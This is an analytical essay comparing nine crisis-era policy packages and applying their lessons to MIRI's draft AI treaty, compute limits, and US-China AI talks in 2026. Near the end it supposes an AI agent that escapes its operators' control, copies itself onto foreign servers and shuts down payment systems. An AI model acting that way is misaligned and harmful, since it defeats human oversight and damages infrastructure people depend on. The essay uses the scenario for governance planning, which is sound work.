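Three differences remain, and two cases are too few to tell which one decided the outcome. Experts agreed more about money than about trade, as Ikenberry stresses. Trade rules also threatened particular industries, which knew what they stood to lose, while few people followed the monetary plan. Finally, Congress approved Bretton Woods while the country was still at war, whereas the charter arrived nearly four years later, when Washington was largely occupied with the Marshall Plan and the Cold War. A charter ready in 1945 might have passed, but it would have lacked most of the exceptions that 56 countries later bargained for.

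## Prior drafting, delegation and elite consensus compared

Six of the nine complex packages passed and three failed. The failures include the May–Johnson bill, the War Department's plan for atomic energy, which Congress dropped in 1946. The table compares all nine on the same six questions.

| Package | Time since the shock | Text | On paper beforehand | Left open, and to whom | Consent needed, and who agreed early | Simpler rival |
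|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue, 2008 | 18 days | 451 pages, about 110 on the rescue | A few weeks of Treasury work, and unrelated bills | Which assets to buy and at what price, to the Treasury | Congress and the president; party leaders agreed, many House members did not | Treasury's three-page draft, never put to a vote |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 45 days | Many sections amending older laws | Parts, probably including rejected proposals | Use of the new powers, to the Justice Department and the courts | Congress and the president; broad agreement on acting, less on civil liberties | None |
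| Nuclear accident conventions | 153 days | 7 and 10 pages | Guidelines close to a full text | Which releases matter, to the country that had the accident | Each government; leaders in both Cold War blocs agreed within a month | One-sentence clause covering weapons, rejected |
| Atomic Energy Act | 360 days | 21 interdependent sections | A rival bill with a similar design | Materials, secrecy and safety rules, to five commissioners | Congress and the president; agreed on a government monopoly, not on the military's role | None |
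| Dodd–Frank Act | About 22 months | 848 printed pages | Proposals, but little legal text | Nearly 400 rules, to regulators | Congress and the president; most Democrats agreed, most Republicans did not | Cap on bank size, defeated |
| Bretton Woods | 31 months from first planning to signing, 17 more to take effect | Two charters, one with 20 articles and five schedules | An unused charter for an Inter-American Bank | Exchange-rate changes and disputed meanings, to the Fund | Each government; British and American experts largely agreed by late 1943 | Starting with the dollar and the pound, not adopted |
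| May–Johnson bill (failed) | 58 days to its introduction | A full bill | The complete text | Nearly everything, to nine part-time commissioners | Congress and the president; Truman and the army agreed at first | None |
| Baruch Plan (failed) | 312 days to its presentation | An 85-page report | Nothing detailed | Dangerous materials and plants, to a world authority | All the great powers; the Soviet Union never agreed | Three-page Soviet ban, also failed |
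| Havana Charter (failed) | About two and a half years to signing | About 100 articles | A British plan from the war years | Requests for exceptions, to the trade organisation | Each government, above all the United States; Congress never agreed | General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which survived |

Six of the nine cases had a simpler rival, and GATT was the only rival that outlasted the longer plan. This is weaker evidence against the simplicity advantage than it seems, because the simpler proposals usually required more from a party that could refuse, such as the nuclear powers, the large banks or, in the case of Paulson's draft, Congress itself, whereas GATT required less than the Havana Charter.

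Bretton Woods is the exception, because its critics offered a simpler and arguably milder alternative and lost. Still, the winning plans in these cases seem to differ from the losing ones more in how much they demanded than in how long they were.

### Prior drafting

Officials had a nearly complete text in only two cases. After Chernobyl, experts turned the existing guidelines into treaties within five months. The War Department's text was further along, since it was already a bill, but it collapsed anyway. If the department had not had to draft it in secret, critics might have got its worst provisions removed sooner.

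Parts prepared in advance are much more common. All six successful packages used some, ranging from a mental health bill that senators had worked on for a decade to Elizabeth Warren's articles proposing a consumer agency. If such articles count, almost every law has some prior drafting, as did the failed Havana Charter. The Baruch Plan had the least, but another year of drafting seems very unlikely to have won Stalin's support.

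Drafting didn't always come before the crisis, either. The Atomic Energy Act's main drafters began writing only after the war, and the Volcker rule had no recent American model. A government can evidently write a complicated law after the shock if it has several months, but it needs existing text if it has only a few weeks. Prior drafting therefore explains how quickly a package can pass better than whether it passes.

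A better test would compare complicated and simple proposals that all have finished texts. Model laws from the Uniform Law Commission, an American interstate body, come close to allowing this comparison. The commission writes them with input from lawmakers in 50 state delegations, then tries to get as many states as possible to pass them. *Linking policy design and policy diffusion to advance both theories* (2025) examines 84 of these laws and measures the complexity of each from its wording. States were less likely to adopt the complex laws and took longer to adopt the ones they did, though the strength of the relationship depended on the measure.

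Every state had a finished text, so having one does not cancel the disadvantage of complexity. This evidence is also better than that from the state studies that looked only at widespread policies, because it includes model laws even if few states want them. But states mostly consider such laws in ordinary times, when a legislature can put off a difficult bill for another year with little harm.

### Delegation to a domestic agency

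Legislators often delegate for reasons unrelated to emergencies. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. If Congress writes the details itself, it needs time and expertise, and its members are encouraged to trade favours. If it leaves the details to an agency, it risks a result it dislikes. Congress should therefore delegate more when a subject is technical and when the president shares its aims.

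They tested this on 257 important laws from 1947 to 1992. Their measure of the freedom that a law gives the executive amounts to

discretion = r × (1 − k/14)

Here r is the share of the law's main provisions that leave a decision to the executive, and k is how many of 14 kinds of limit the law puts on those decisions, such as expiry dates, required reports and rights of appeal. If half the provisions delegate and the law has seven kinds of limit, discretion is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

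The average was only 0.18. Laws gave the executive about four percentage points less discretion when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency. They gave it more when the committee in charge held many hearings, which Epstein and O'Halloran took as a sign that the subject was complicated.

These results help explain why Congress, after 22 months of work, still left hundreds of decisions to regulators in the Dodd–Frank Act. Finance is technical, and one party controlled both Congress and the White House, so the theory predicts heavy delegation even without an emergency. The bank rescue fits less well, because a Democratic Congress gave a Republican administration broad discretion. But an average effect of four points allows for many exceptions, and fear of a financial collapse could easily outweigh it.

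The limits that Congress imposed in 2001 and 2008 were also less unusual than they look, because legislators bargain for similar limits outside crises. Half of the 257 laws put an expiry date on some delegated power, and 55 percent required reports.

Congress passed all 257 laws, so the study can't show whether delegation helps a bill pass. But long bills can pass without it. Twenty-five of the laws gave the executive no discretion, including the Internal Revenue Code of 1954, with 71 main provisions, and the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981, with 80. The average law had 45. Members wrote the details of these tax laws themselves because they wanted to decide who got tax breaks.

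### Delegation to an international body

*Sovereignty and Delegation in International Organizations* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 2007) builds a model around the difference that a country can leave an international organisation if it dislikes what the organisation does, while Congress cannot leave its arrangements with the president. The United States, for example, left UNESCO in 1984.

In the model, an organisation chooses a level of cooperation between 0 and 1. For nuclear weapons, 0 might mean no limits on development or testing and 1 a complete ban. Each government has a level it would choose on its own. If it joins, it must adopt the organisation's level, but it also gains from the other members, especially the important ones. These benefits grow with the level of cooperation. The more a government gains from the other members, the further from its own preference a policy can be and still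 be acceptable to it.

The organisation's power is limited by what Epstein and O'Halloran call the "biggest weakest link", the least willing country whose departure would make it collapse. For the Baruch Plan, that country was the Soviet Union. Within about a year, the Soviet Union turned down detailed plans for both atomic control and the International Monetary Fund, but only the Baruch Plan failed, because the Fund could work without Soviet membership. The indispensable member for both the Fund and the trade organisation was the United States, which joined the Fund and let the trade organisation fail.

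Guzman and Landsidle (2008) argue in *The Myth of International Delegation* that governments rarely delegate important powers to international bodies other than the European Union and the United Nations Security Council. They are responding to American politicians who fear a world government, which gives them a reason to understate delegation, but quantitative evidence supports their claim.

*When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos 2008) found that almost half of a sample of treaties delegated something, most often dispute settlement. Guzman and Landsidle point out that none of the nearly one hundred treaties in the sample let an outside body add new rules. Baruch's proposal for an authority that owned the world's uranium mines would have gone far beyond what treaties normally delegate.

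Hawkins, Lake and colleagues find that the reasons for delegating at home and abroad overlap considerably. They may be right, but with the atomic plans of 1946, the decision whether to delegate still depended on who would receive the power.

Whether states keep control as a group also matters. In *Delegation and pooling*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) distinguish delegation, a conditional grant of authority to an independent body, from pooling, in which states make decisions together. The Fund pooled authority through weighted votes that favoured the United States, while the trade organisation would have had one vote per country. This may be another reason Congress accepted the Fund but not the trade organisation, although American critics complained more about the exceptions in the organisation's charter.

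All three failed plans delegated heavily. The 1986 conventions delegated very little, since they left the main judgement to the country where the accident happened. Delegation is therefore not enough to get a complex package adopted, and a package can sometimes pass without it. It can still help by postponing particular disputes, as it did with the mortgage rules in Dodd–Frank.

### What treaty makers leave open

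Treaties can also stay flexible without giving power to anyone. For *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), trained coders examined a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations and judged that uncertainty about future conditions was a problem in 66 percent of 145 agreements, and in 80 percent of the economic ones. The greater this uncertainty, the more likely governments were to give a treaty an end date.

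Koremenos's later book of the same title reports that the typical agreement has an end date and a right to withdraw. The typical agreement does not create a new international body or include an escape clause, which would let a member suspend a duty without leaving.

Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, describes such provisions as insurance policies. A reluctant government may be more willing to join if it can revise or abandon its commitment when the benefits disappoint. The opt-outs in the nuclear Assistance Convention and the open-ended transitional period at Bretton Woods fit this description. The same method backfired in Havana, where the charter lost support in Washington because of its exceptions.

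Some of the most important drafting choices are about what to leave out. Koremenos (2011) argues that governments may omit a major provision by design, and contrasts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains no punishments, with the coffee agreements of the 1960s, which set out punishments in great detail. Baruch could have avoided an early fight over the veto by leaving punishment out of the atomic plan, as the American consultants had done.

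### Whose agreement, and when

Elite consensus can easily become a circular explanation, because any law that passes has the consent it needed. Agreement on the day of the vote therefore doesn't explain why the law passed. The test is whether the main parties agreed before anyone wrote the text.

After Chernobyl, governments agreed before negotiations began that there should be treaties on warnings and help. At Bretton Woods, much of the agreement came from the drafting itself. The economists Ikenberry studied shared an outlook from early on, but Britain gave up its demand for unlimited obligations on creditor countries only after two years of competing drafts. Nearly everyone involved in the Atomic Energy Act accepted a government monopoly early, and the Vandenberg amendment settled the remaining disagreements. Party leaders agreed on the 2008 bank rescue before the House first voted on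 it, but the House rejected it anyway. The banks and most Republicans never agreed to Dodd–Frank.

The May–Johnson bill complicates the comparison, because it began with the support of the president, the army and the government's leading science administrators. Scientists who opposed the bill got their objections to members of Congress, and the agreement among its early backers broke down when the sponsors couldn't answer them.

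Consensus still fits the cases better than prior drafting or delegation if it means the lasting consent of everyone who could block the package, rather than general agreement. Every failure lacked such consent from at least one party, and several successes passed despite considerable opposition from people who couldn't block them. This is close to a truism, but it is useful when an observer can identify in advance a party whose consent is indispensable, as anyone could have identified the Soviet Union in June 1946.

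Consensus and delegation may not be separate explanations. In Awad and Riquelme's (2024) formal model, states delegate to an international organisation only if their aims are already close enough and they know each other's preferences fairly well. If the model is right, delegation follows from prior agreement.

Koremenos's data seem to point the other way, because treaties delegate more to outside bodies when they have many members that differ from each other. The most likely explanation is that much of this delegation sends disputes to courts and arbitrators, and states with different aims may want an outsider to settle disputes without wanting a common government. The data also include only treaties that states managed to conclude.

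### Four rival explanations

**Most of the successful packages had more time than the word "crisis" suggests.** Only the PATRIOT Act and the bank rescue passed within two months. The nuclear conventions took five months and are barely complex. The other three took between one year and several. Those three, half of the successes, are evidence of what governments can do in the aftermath of a shock, when officials have time to hold hearings and rewrite drafts. This greatly weakens any broad claim that complicated laws do well in emergencies. But extra time can't explain the two American laws that passed in weeks, or the failure of the Havana Charter, which had more time than almost any other plan.

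**One dominant state or party.** The United States used its wealth to settle most of the disputes at Bretton Woods, and Democratic majorities passed Dodd–Frank. But the United States was just as rich when the Havana Charter failed, and it was the only country with atomic bombs when the Baruch Plan failed. A dominant side succeeded when it could act without its opponents or had something they badly needed, such as the loan Britain accepted in 1945.

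**Separate bargains in one bill** explain most of the bank rescue's length and some of Dodd–Frank's, but not the difficulty of their central plans. Bargaining also makes it harder to compare long texts with short ones. Hurka (2022) treats complexity as a feature of the compromise behind a proposal, and The Loop links more complex European Commission proposals to the European Parliament's power to amend and veto them.

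If the sponsors of long texts have usually bargained for consent already, complicated bills will pass fairly often even if their complexity makes them harder to pass.

**One explanation is that a short description hid a long text.** Supporters were using "civilian control" and "Bretton Woods or World War III" before the vote, which supports this explanation. But opponents can use slogans too, as they did when they called the proposed trade organisation a "superstate". The organisation was popular in polls, but that did not persuade Congress.

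### Does the short description rescue the simplicity advantage?

The original claim implied that drafters should keep laws short, because a long one would lose. If a law of 21 interlocking sections counts as simple when a women's club can sum it up in two words, that no longer follows. The claim loses most of its content and becomes one about campaigning.

A testable version of this claim would predict, for example, that complex packages without a familiar one-line case before the vote fail more often than those with one. The few cases here give this prediction little support. The nuclear conventions passed with almost no public campaign, and most people paid little attention to Dodd–Frank. The slogans seem to have mattered in 1945 and 1946, when ordinary voters and organisations were writing to Congress about bills that few of them could have followed. Slogans matter less where a handful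 of officials decide.

### How much nine cases can show

Nine cases can refute strong claims. One failure with a complete draft shows that a complete draft does not guarantee success, and one complicated law that passed in 18 days shows that such a law can pass that quickly. But the cases can't show how often anything happens, because they are famous and remembered for their outcomes. Koremenos makes the same complaint about older research on international cooperation, in which researchers typically chose case studies to illustrate their theories.

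Nine cases are also too few to separate seven explanations, three main ones and four rivals. Each explanation can be present or absent, which allows 128 combinations, and at least 119 of them have no case. A reader who prefers one explanation can therefore nearly always fit it to the cases.

A proper sample would start from crises. For each one, a researcher would list every proposal made by someone with a realistic chance of being heard, including proposals that never reached a vote. If complex proposals pass 5 percent of the time and simple ones 20 percent, a study would need about 75 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. If the rates were 10 and 20 percent, it would need about 200 of each.

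Even a random sample of registered treaties can't supply this list, because negotiations that collapse leave no treaty to register. But Koremenos's method is worth copying. One group of coders judged what problem each treaty was meant to solve, and a different group answered more than 500 questions about its design, so the first judgement could not influence the second. A study of crises would also need coders who judged each proposal without knowing whether it passed.

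The choice of measure could still distort the result. Koremenos built two indexes of how completely a treaty spells out its terms, using the same components and the same 142 treaties. One index had almost no correlation with whether a treaty sent disputes to a court or arbitrator (−0.03), while the other had a substantial negative correlation (−0.45). Senninger adds that researchers sometimes use a bill's length to measure delegation, which makes length useless for testing whether complex bills delegate more.

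The sample should also follow each law after it passes, because a complicated package can lose much of its effect in the years it takes to carry out. Haag, Hurka and Kaplaner, in *Policy complexity and implementation performance in the European Union*, studied 998 EU directives, which are laws that each member state must write into its own legal system. States were later in doing this for complex directives, and the European Commission was more likely to open proceedings against states over them. Earlier studies had contradicted each other, partly because most measured complexity only by counting the recitals at the front of a directive.

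The hardest thing to measure would be how much each proposal demands, and from whom. Software can count words and cross-references in thousands of texts, but judging what people would have had to give up by accepting a clause takes someone who knows the politics of the time. Without that judgement, researchers could mistake the effect of a plan's demands for the effect of its length, even with a large sample.

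## What the cases imply for detailed AI treaty drafts

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft has fifteen articles and runs to more than fifty pages with commentary and appendices. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that governments are not ready to sign it. They want leaders to have a text to negotiate from if that changes, much as Friedman advised.

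### Limits on training and chips

The draft regulates AI training through compute thresholds, which are limits on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, and operations are easier to count. The rules are:

- Up to 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
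- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval in advance and must accept monitoring.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption, for example for medical technology.
- Further training of a model that already exists is illegal above 10^23.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Under the limits, people could keep using those models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

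Inspectors can't see computations from outside, so the draft also controls the chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a site that governments had declared and could inspect.

The two limits fit together. With efficient settings, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations a second, so

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

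An unmonitored owner could therefore reach the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. If negotiators raised the chip limit to 160 H100s as a concession, reaching the upper threshold would take only about ten weeks, and the ban on large training runs would become much harder to enforce. Like the Atomic Energy Act, the draft is hard to follow mainly because its parts depend on each other.

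Article VIII of the draft also restricts research, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a limit on operations alone would weaken every year. It covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research that would help people evade inspection, such as methods for training one model across many scattered computers.

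### Who would run it

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and new decisions would have to be unanimous. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the technical rules. Either country could veto the body's decisions.

The exception is when waiting would create a security risk. The technical body's director-general could then immediately change the compute thresholds, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. Article III is unclear about whether either country could veto the change sooner.

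The table sorts the articles by what they settle and what they leave for later. It draws on the text and MIRI's *Summary*.

| Article | Settled in the text | Left open, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| I. Purpose | No member may build superintelligence or let others build it on its territory | Which activities lead towards it, to the later articles and the technical body |
| II. Definitions | The compute thresholds and the 16-chip limit | The exact definition of an AI chip, to an annex |
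| III. Institutions | Two council members, unanimity and vetoes | Which other countries join the council, to the council |
| IV. Training | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve monitored runs | Permitted techniques and exemptions, to the technical body |
| V. Existing chips | Members have 120 days to gather and register them | How many sites are too many to monitor, to the technical body |
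| VI. New chips | Members track them from the factory onwards | Which factories, and how, to an annex |
| VII. Use of chips | A site that inspectors can't check must shut down | Methods of checking, to the technical body |
| VIII and IX. Research | Dangerous research is restricted, and each member puts an agency in charge | Where the boundary lies, to the technical body |
| X. Information | Members protect whistleblowers and may ask for short-notice inspections | How much intelligence to share, to each member |
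| XI and XII. Disputes and force | Members answer inquiries within five days and use force only as a last resort | Whether someone broke the rules, to the council |
| XIII. Testing | The technical body may test new models in secret | What to publish, to the director-general |
| XIV and XV. Changes and withdrawal | Review every three years, and a year's notice before leaving | What a departing member must do in that year, to the council and the technical body |

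The draft specifies more than Paulson's request for $700 billion did, because it sets the numbers, the deadlines and who can block a decision. It most resembles the IMF's charter, which set exact quotas but left the IMF's directors to resolve disputes about what the charter meant.

The draft is less finished than it looks, though, because the missing annexes would cover some of the hardest technical questions, including which factories to monitor and how. Experts from both countries would have to write the annexes, and each side would look for ways the other could cheat.

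### Modules, a rival plan and a plain ban

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, also want texts ready before a crisis. But they recommend a set of "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments could combine to suit the event. They set three conditions:

- Governments agree beforehand on the core of each text, including the main duties and, in general terms, how to enforce them.
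- The texts come in modules and are easy to amend.
- Existing bodies can do at least some of the enforcement.

Agreed "red lines", meaning unacceptable risks such as AI that helps design biological weapons, would trigger particular modules.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 reduces the use of a group of gases called hydrofluorocarbons. An American-led draft had existed for years before governments were willing to adopt it. This is good evidence that a draft can remain usable until governments are ready to adopt it. But the amendment added to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty with working institutions, and AI has no comparable treaty to amend.

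Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest that governments could write these texts in calm times and leave difficult questions about enforcement, costs and sovereignty for the approval stage. That would make drafting easier, but those questions usually decided the outcome in the earlier cases. For example, the Soviet Union discussed the Baruch Plan for months but still refused to let foreigners run its mines.

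The MIRI draft would be difficult to divide into modules. The chip limit means little without the training limits, and those weaken quickly without the limits on research. Some parts could still stand alone:

- protection for whistleblowers
- a national register of large chip clusters
- definitions and units of measurement
- advance notice of large training runs, from MIRI's suggested path to the treaty

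None of these would stop anyone from building superintelligence. As in 1986, the easiest parts to remove are mostly those that require the least from governments.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has its own proposal, Plan A. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, commented on earlier versions of the MIRI report, though Scher and colleagues note that commenters don't necessarily endorse it. The people writing detailed plans are evidently in touch with each other, but they don't have the power to adopt one.

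Others want only a ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) is one sentence that calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Article I of the MIRI draft is similar, and a government could sign Article I without the other fourteen articles.

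A short ban on superintelligence would need detailed rules to be enforceable, because someone would have to decide whether a company was breaking it. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely wait to see whether a model meets that definition. The draft therefore assumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The Acheson–Lilienthal report applied the same reasoning to uranium mines.

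A plain ban would be easier to explain than the MIRI draft but not much easier to accept, because it would also require the United States and China to give up something they are competing for. It would probably be more useful as a public argument for a longer treaty than as a treaty on its own, much as "civilian control" was the public argument for the Atomic Energy Act.

### Preparing for the wrong crisis

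Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, objects that a plan made before a shock may not fit the shock that occurs. This is a serious problem because the possible shocks vary so much. Wilkinson and colleagues list attackers who use AI to make a pathogen, autonomous weapons that pick the wrong target, and a failure at a few AI companies that brings down banks and hospitals.

The MIRI draft would do little about most of these disasters in the short run, because it limits the training of new models and any of the disasters could involve existing ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If a model capable of causing a catastrophe already existed, governments would also need to control how people run models, which would be more intrusive.

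A poor fit could do harm in two ways. Leaders might ignore the draft because it didn't address the disaster in front of them, or they might adopt it anyway because it was available, which is Romano's complaint about the consumer bureau. MIRI's supporters might welcome adoption, since they think superintelligence is the greater danger whatever the crisis. But if members later decided that their reason for adopting the treaty was mistaken, they could stop supporting it, and any of them could leave with a year's notice.

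Modules only reduce the problem, because drafters still have to guess which ones to write. The safest preparations are those that would help in nearly any AI crisis, such as trained inspectors, a record of where the chips are, and officials in both countries who know whom to call.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to much less than any of these plans proposes. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean that the talks concern the systems MIRI wants to ban.

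The channel has few public rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on November 17, 2026 that official statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Even the short Early Notification Convention of 1986 was more specific on both points.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

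The leaders met on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes the main AI result that Bessent reported afterwards, which concerned the military. He said in one sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in another he applied the rule only to "major" operations. The difference is large, since an army might use AI for thousands of minor decisions a day.

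China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on military AI. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

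This slightly supports the simplicity advantage, because the two leaders could agree on a one-line principle while nobody was negotiating a long text. But the principle also requires little of either side, has no inspections and lets each army judge its own conduct.

Meanwhile, the rivalry continues. That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

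Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI by early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in Transformer that month, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

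Any of the three bills would give the United States an agency that could later carry out a treaty. The MIRI draft requires such an agency in each country, so these bills may do more to prepare for a treaty than another draft would.

### Who would have to agree

A treaty needs both the United States and China, because either could continue towards superintelligence alone. Neither has accepted the central idea of the MIRI draft. Wilkinson and colleagues judged in March 2026 that the United States had no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. They also thought China could not accept outsiders seeing its companies' model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model.

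The draft requires this kind of access. For a monitored run, a developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data, and supply copies of the model on request. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site, before it started, so a company in either country would need the signature of an official from the other.

The draft would fail today if judged by whether those who can block it consented early. A crisis could change that quickly, as Chernobyl did for the 1986 treaties, but those treaties required little of governments, and this draft would require them to slow down their most valuable industry.

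Scientists have moved faster than governments. Wilkinson and colleagues mention the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together leading American, Chinese and other researchers since 2023, and a 2025 appeal for global red lines from more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts. But these researchers, unlike Keynes and White, are not writing their governments' proposals.

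Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce them, but neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands would have a seat on the council at first. Because China would object to Taiwan's membership, Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound without joining, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The "bilateral-first" method worked at Bretton Woods, where the smaller countries wanted dollars from the United States. Under the AI draft, smaller countries would mostly be giving something up, although its supporters hope to offer them security and access to AI for permitted uses.

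### Would rivals trust a shared body?

The draft keeps the veto, so it avoids the feature of the Baruch Plan that the Soviet Union attacked most. Neither China nor the United States could be outvoted. In Hooghe and Marks's terms, the two countries would mostly pool authority instead of delegating it. The technical body could act against a member's wishes only through the thirty-day emergency changes, if at all.

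This makes the draft easier to accept but harder to enforce. The council has to approve short-notice inspections and, going by the wording of Article III alone, a country could block an inspection of its own sites. It could also refuse to agree that it had broken the rules.

MIRI's answer is to let each country gather its own intelligence and act on it. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, launch a limited cyberattack or military strike, and the council would review the strike. A veto matters less if members can act without a vote, as in the United Nations commission's report of 1946. But the treaty's final safeguard is then the threat of an attack, which few governments would want to carry out against a nuclear power.

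The shared body would also have to start from nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises tend to activate existing institutions, and in 1986 the IAEA already had staff, members and working drafts. No international organisation has inspectors who know how to check how a data centre is being used. National AI safety institutes could supply some of the expertise, but they have no power to inspect another country's sites.

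### How quickly the numbers go out of date

The guidelines that experts used after Chernobyl had no numerical limit on releases, so they were still usable a year later. The MIRI draft depends on numbers that lose force while it waits. If the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of g each year, then after t years a limit of 10^24 allows models as capable as

10^24 × g^t

operations would have produced at the start.

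Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of g = 3. At that rate, a year after publication, a developer could have matched DeepSeek-V3 while staying within the draft's upper limit, though the draft originally put that model out of reach. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gives a later estimate of about sixfold a year.

The lower limit has the same problem. After 4.2 years if g is 3, or 2.6 years if g is 6, a training run of 10^22 operations would match one of 10^24 today. That run would need no permission and would take 16 H100s about a week.

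The research restrictions are supposed to slow this down, but they can't do so until the treaty is in force. The calculation also assumes steady progress, but one good idea can make a sudden difference. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

The technical body could lower the thresholds, but either country could veto the change. An emergency reduction would expire after thirty days if either country objected, and the old limit would return even though it had become weaker, so a country that wanted looser rules could simply object and wait. Negotiators could instead write a yearly reduction into the treaty and require both countries' consent to stop it. They would have to agree in advance on a rate that nobody can forecast well, but a mistaken rate would be easier to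 correct than a limit that always becomes weaker.

The draft's reasoning may also go out of date. It assumes that developers need huge amounts of computing power to advance and that no existing model can do much of their research. Leading laboratories already use AI for a growing share of their research, so a treaty adopted in a few years might also need to limit what people do with existing models.

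A draft that left the numbers blank would stay current longer, but negotiators would then have to settle the most contentious question during the crisis. Keeping the numbers and having someone revise them every few months would probably be better.

### One incident, followed for 22 months

Suppose an AI agent built by an American company escapes its operators' control, copies itself onto rented servers in several countries and shuts down payment systems in the United States and China for four days. This is a favourable case for cooperation because it fits the conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues associate with lasting reform. The harm is undeniable and affects both major powers, and finance already has respected experts and international institutions.

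The cases suggest that Congress could pass a page or two by day 7. It authorised military force three days after September 11, so it could plausibly authorise the president to shut down dangerous AI systems. The White House would write the first draft and probably ask for too much. Legislators could narrow it, but would have no time to settle what counts as dangerous. Trump and Xi could use the new channel, issue a joint statement and ask their countries' companies to pause some work. No treaty in the earlier cases moved this fast.

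By day 45, Congress could pass a long law, as it did with the PATRIOT Act. Much of the text would come from the three proposals already before it, and the rest from the executive's requests. Legislators who hadn't read the bill might insist on expiry dates and reports. The law could include a register of chip clusters, since companies would only have to report what they own. A working regulator would take longer. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress used that timetable, they would begin about 19 or 20 months after the incident.

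The two governments could also decide by then who will respond on the channel and which incidents to report. They could call a meeting of experts, as the IAEA's governors did 25 days after Chernobyl.

By month 5, they could have a short treaty on reporting incidents and helping each other stop them. They would work from whatever the Super Intelligence Dialogue had written before the incident, as experts worked from the guidelines in 1986. If the Dialogue had produced only general principles, five months would be optimistic. The MIRI draft could contribute definitions, but its main articles would go far beyond that treaty's subject.

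The experts would probably leave out military systems, as their predecessors left out nuclear weapons. They might also require countries to report incidents of "international significance" without defining that phrase.

By month 22, the United States could have a detailed law like Dodd–Frank, passed after long hearings and heavy lobbying. Agencies would still be writing many of the rules, and some of the public anger would have faded. AI companies would have had more than a year to argue for exemptions.

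A treaty limiting AI training would be possible by this date only if the American and Chinese governments had both decided within the first few months that they wanted one. Bretton Woods took 31 months even though its main authors were allies. The MIRI draft could save some time, but officials would still have to negotiate the inspections and the annexes. Ratification would come later, and members would then have 120 days to register their chips.

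The numbers would also need changing. If efficiency had kept improving at the rates above, a limit of 10^24 operations would allow models that would have needed about 7 or 27 times as many on the day of the incident, depending on the rate. The limit would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^23 or 4 × 10^22 to be as strict as it was that day.

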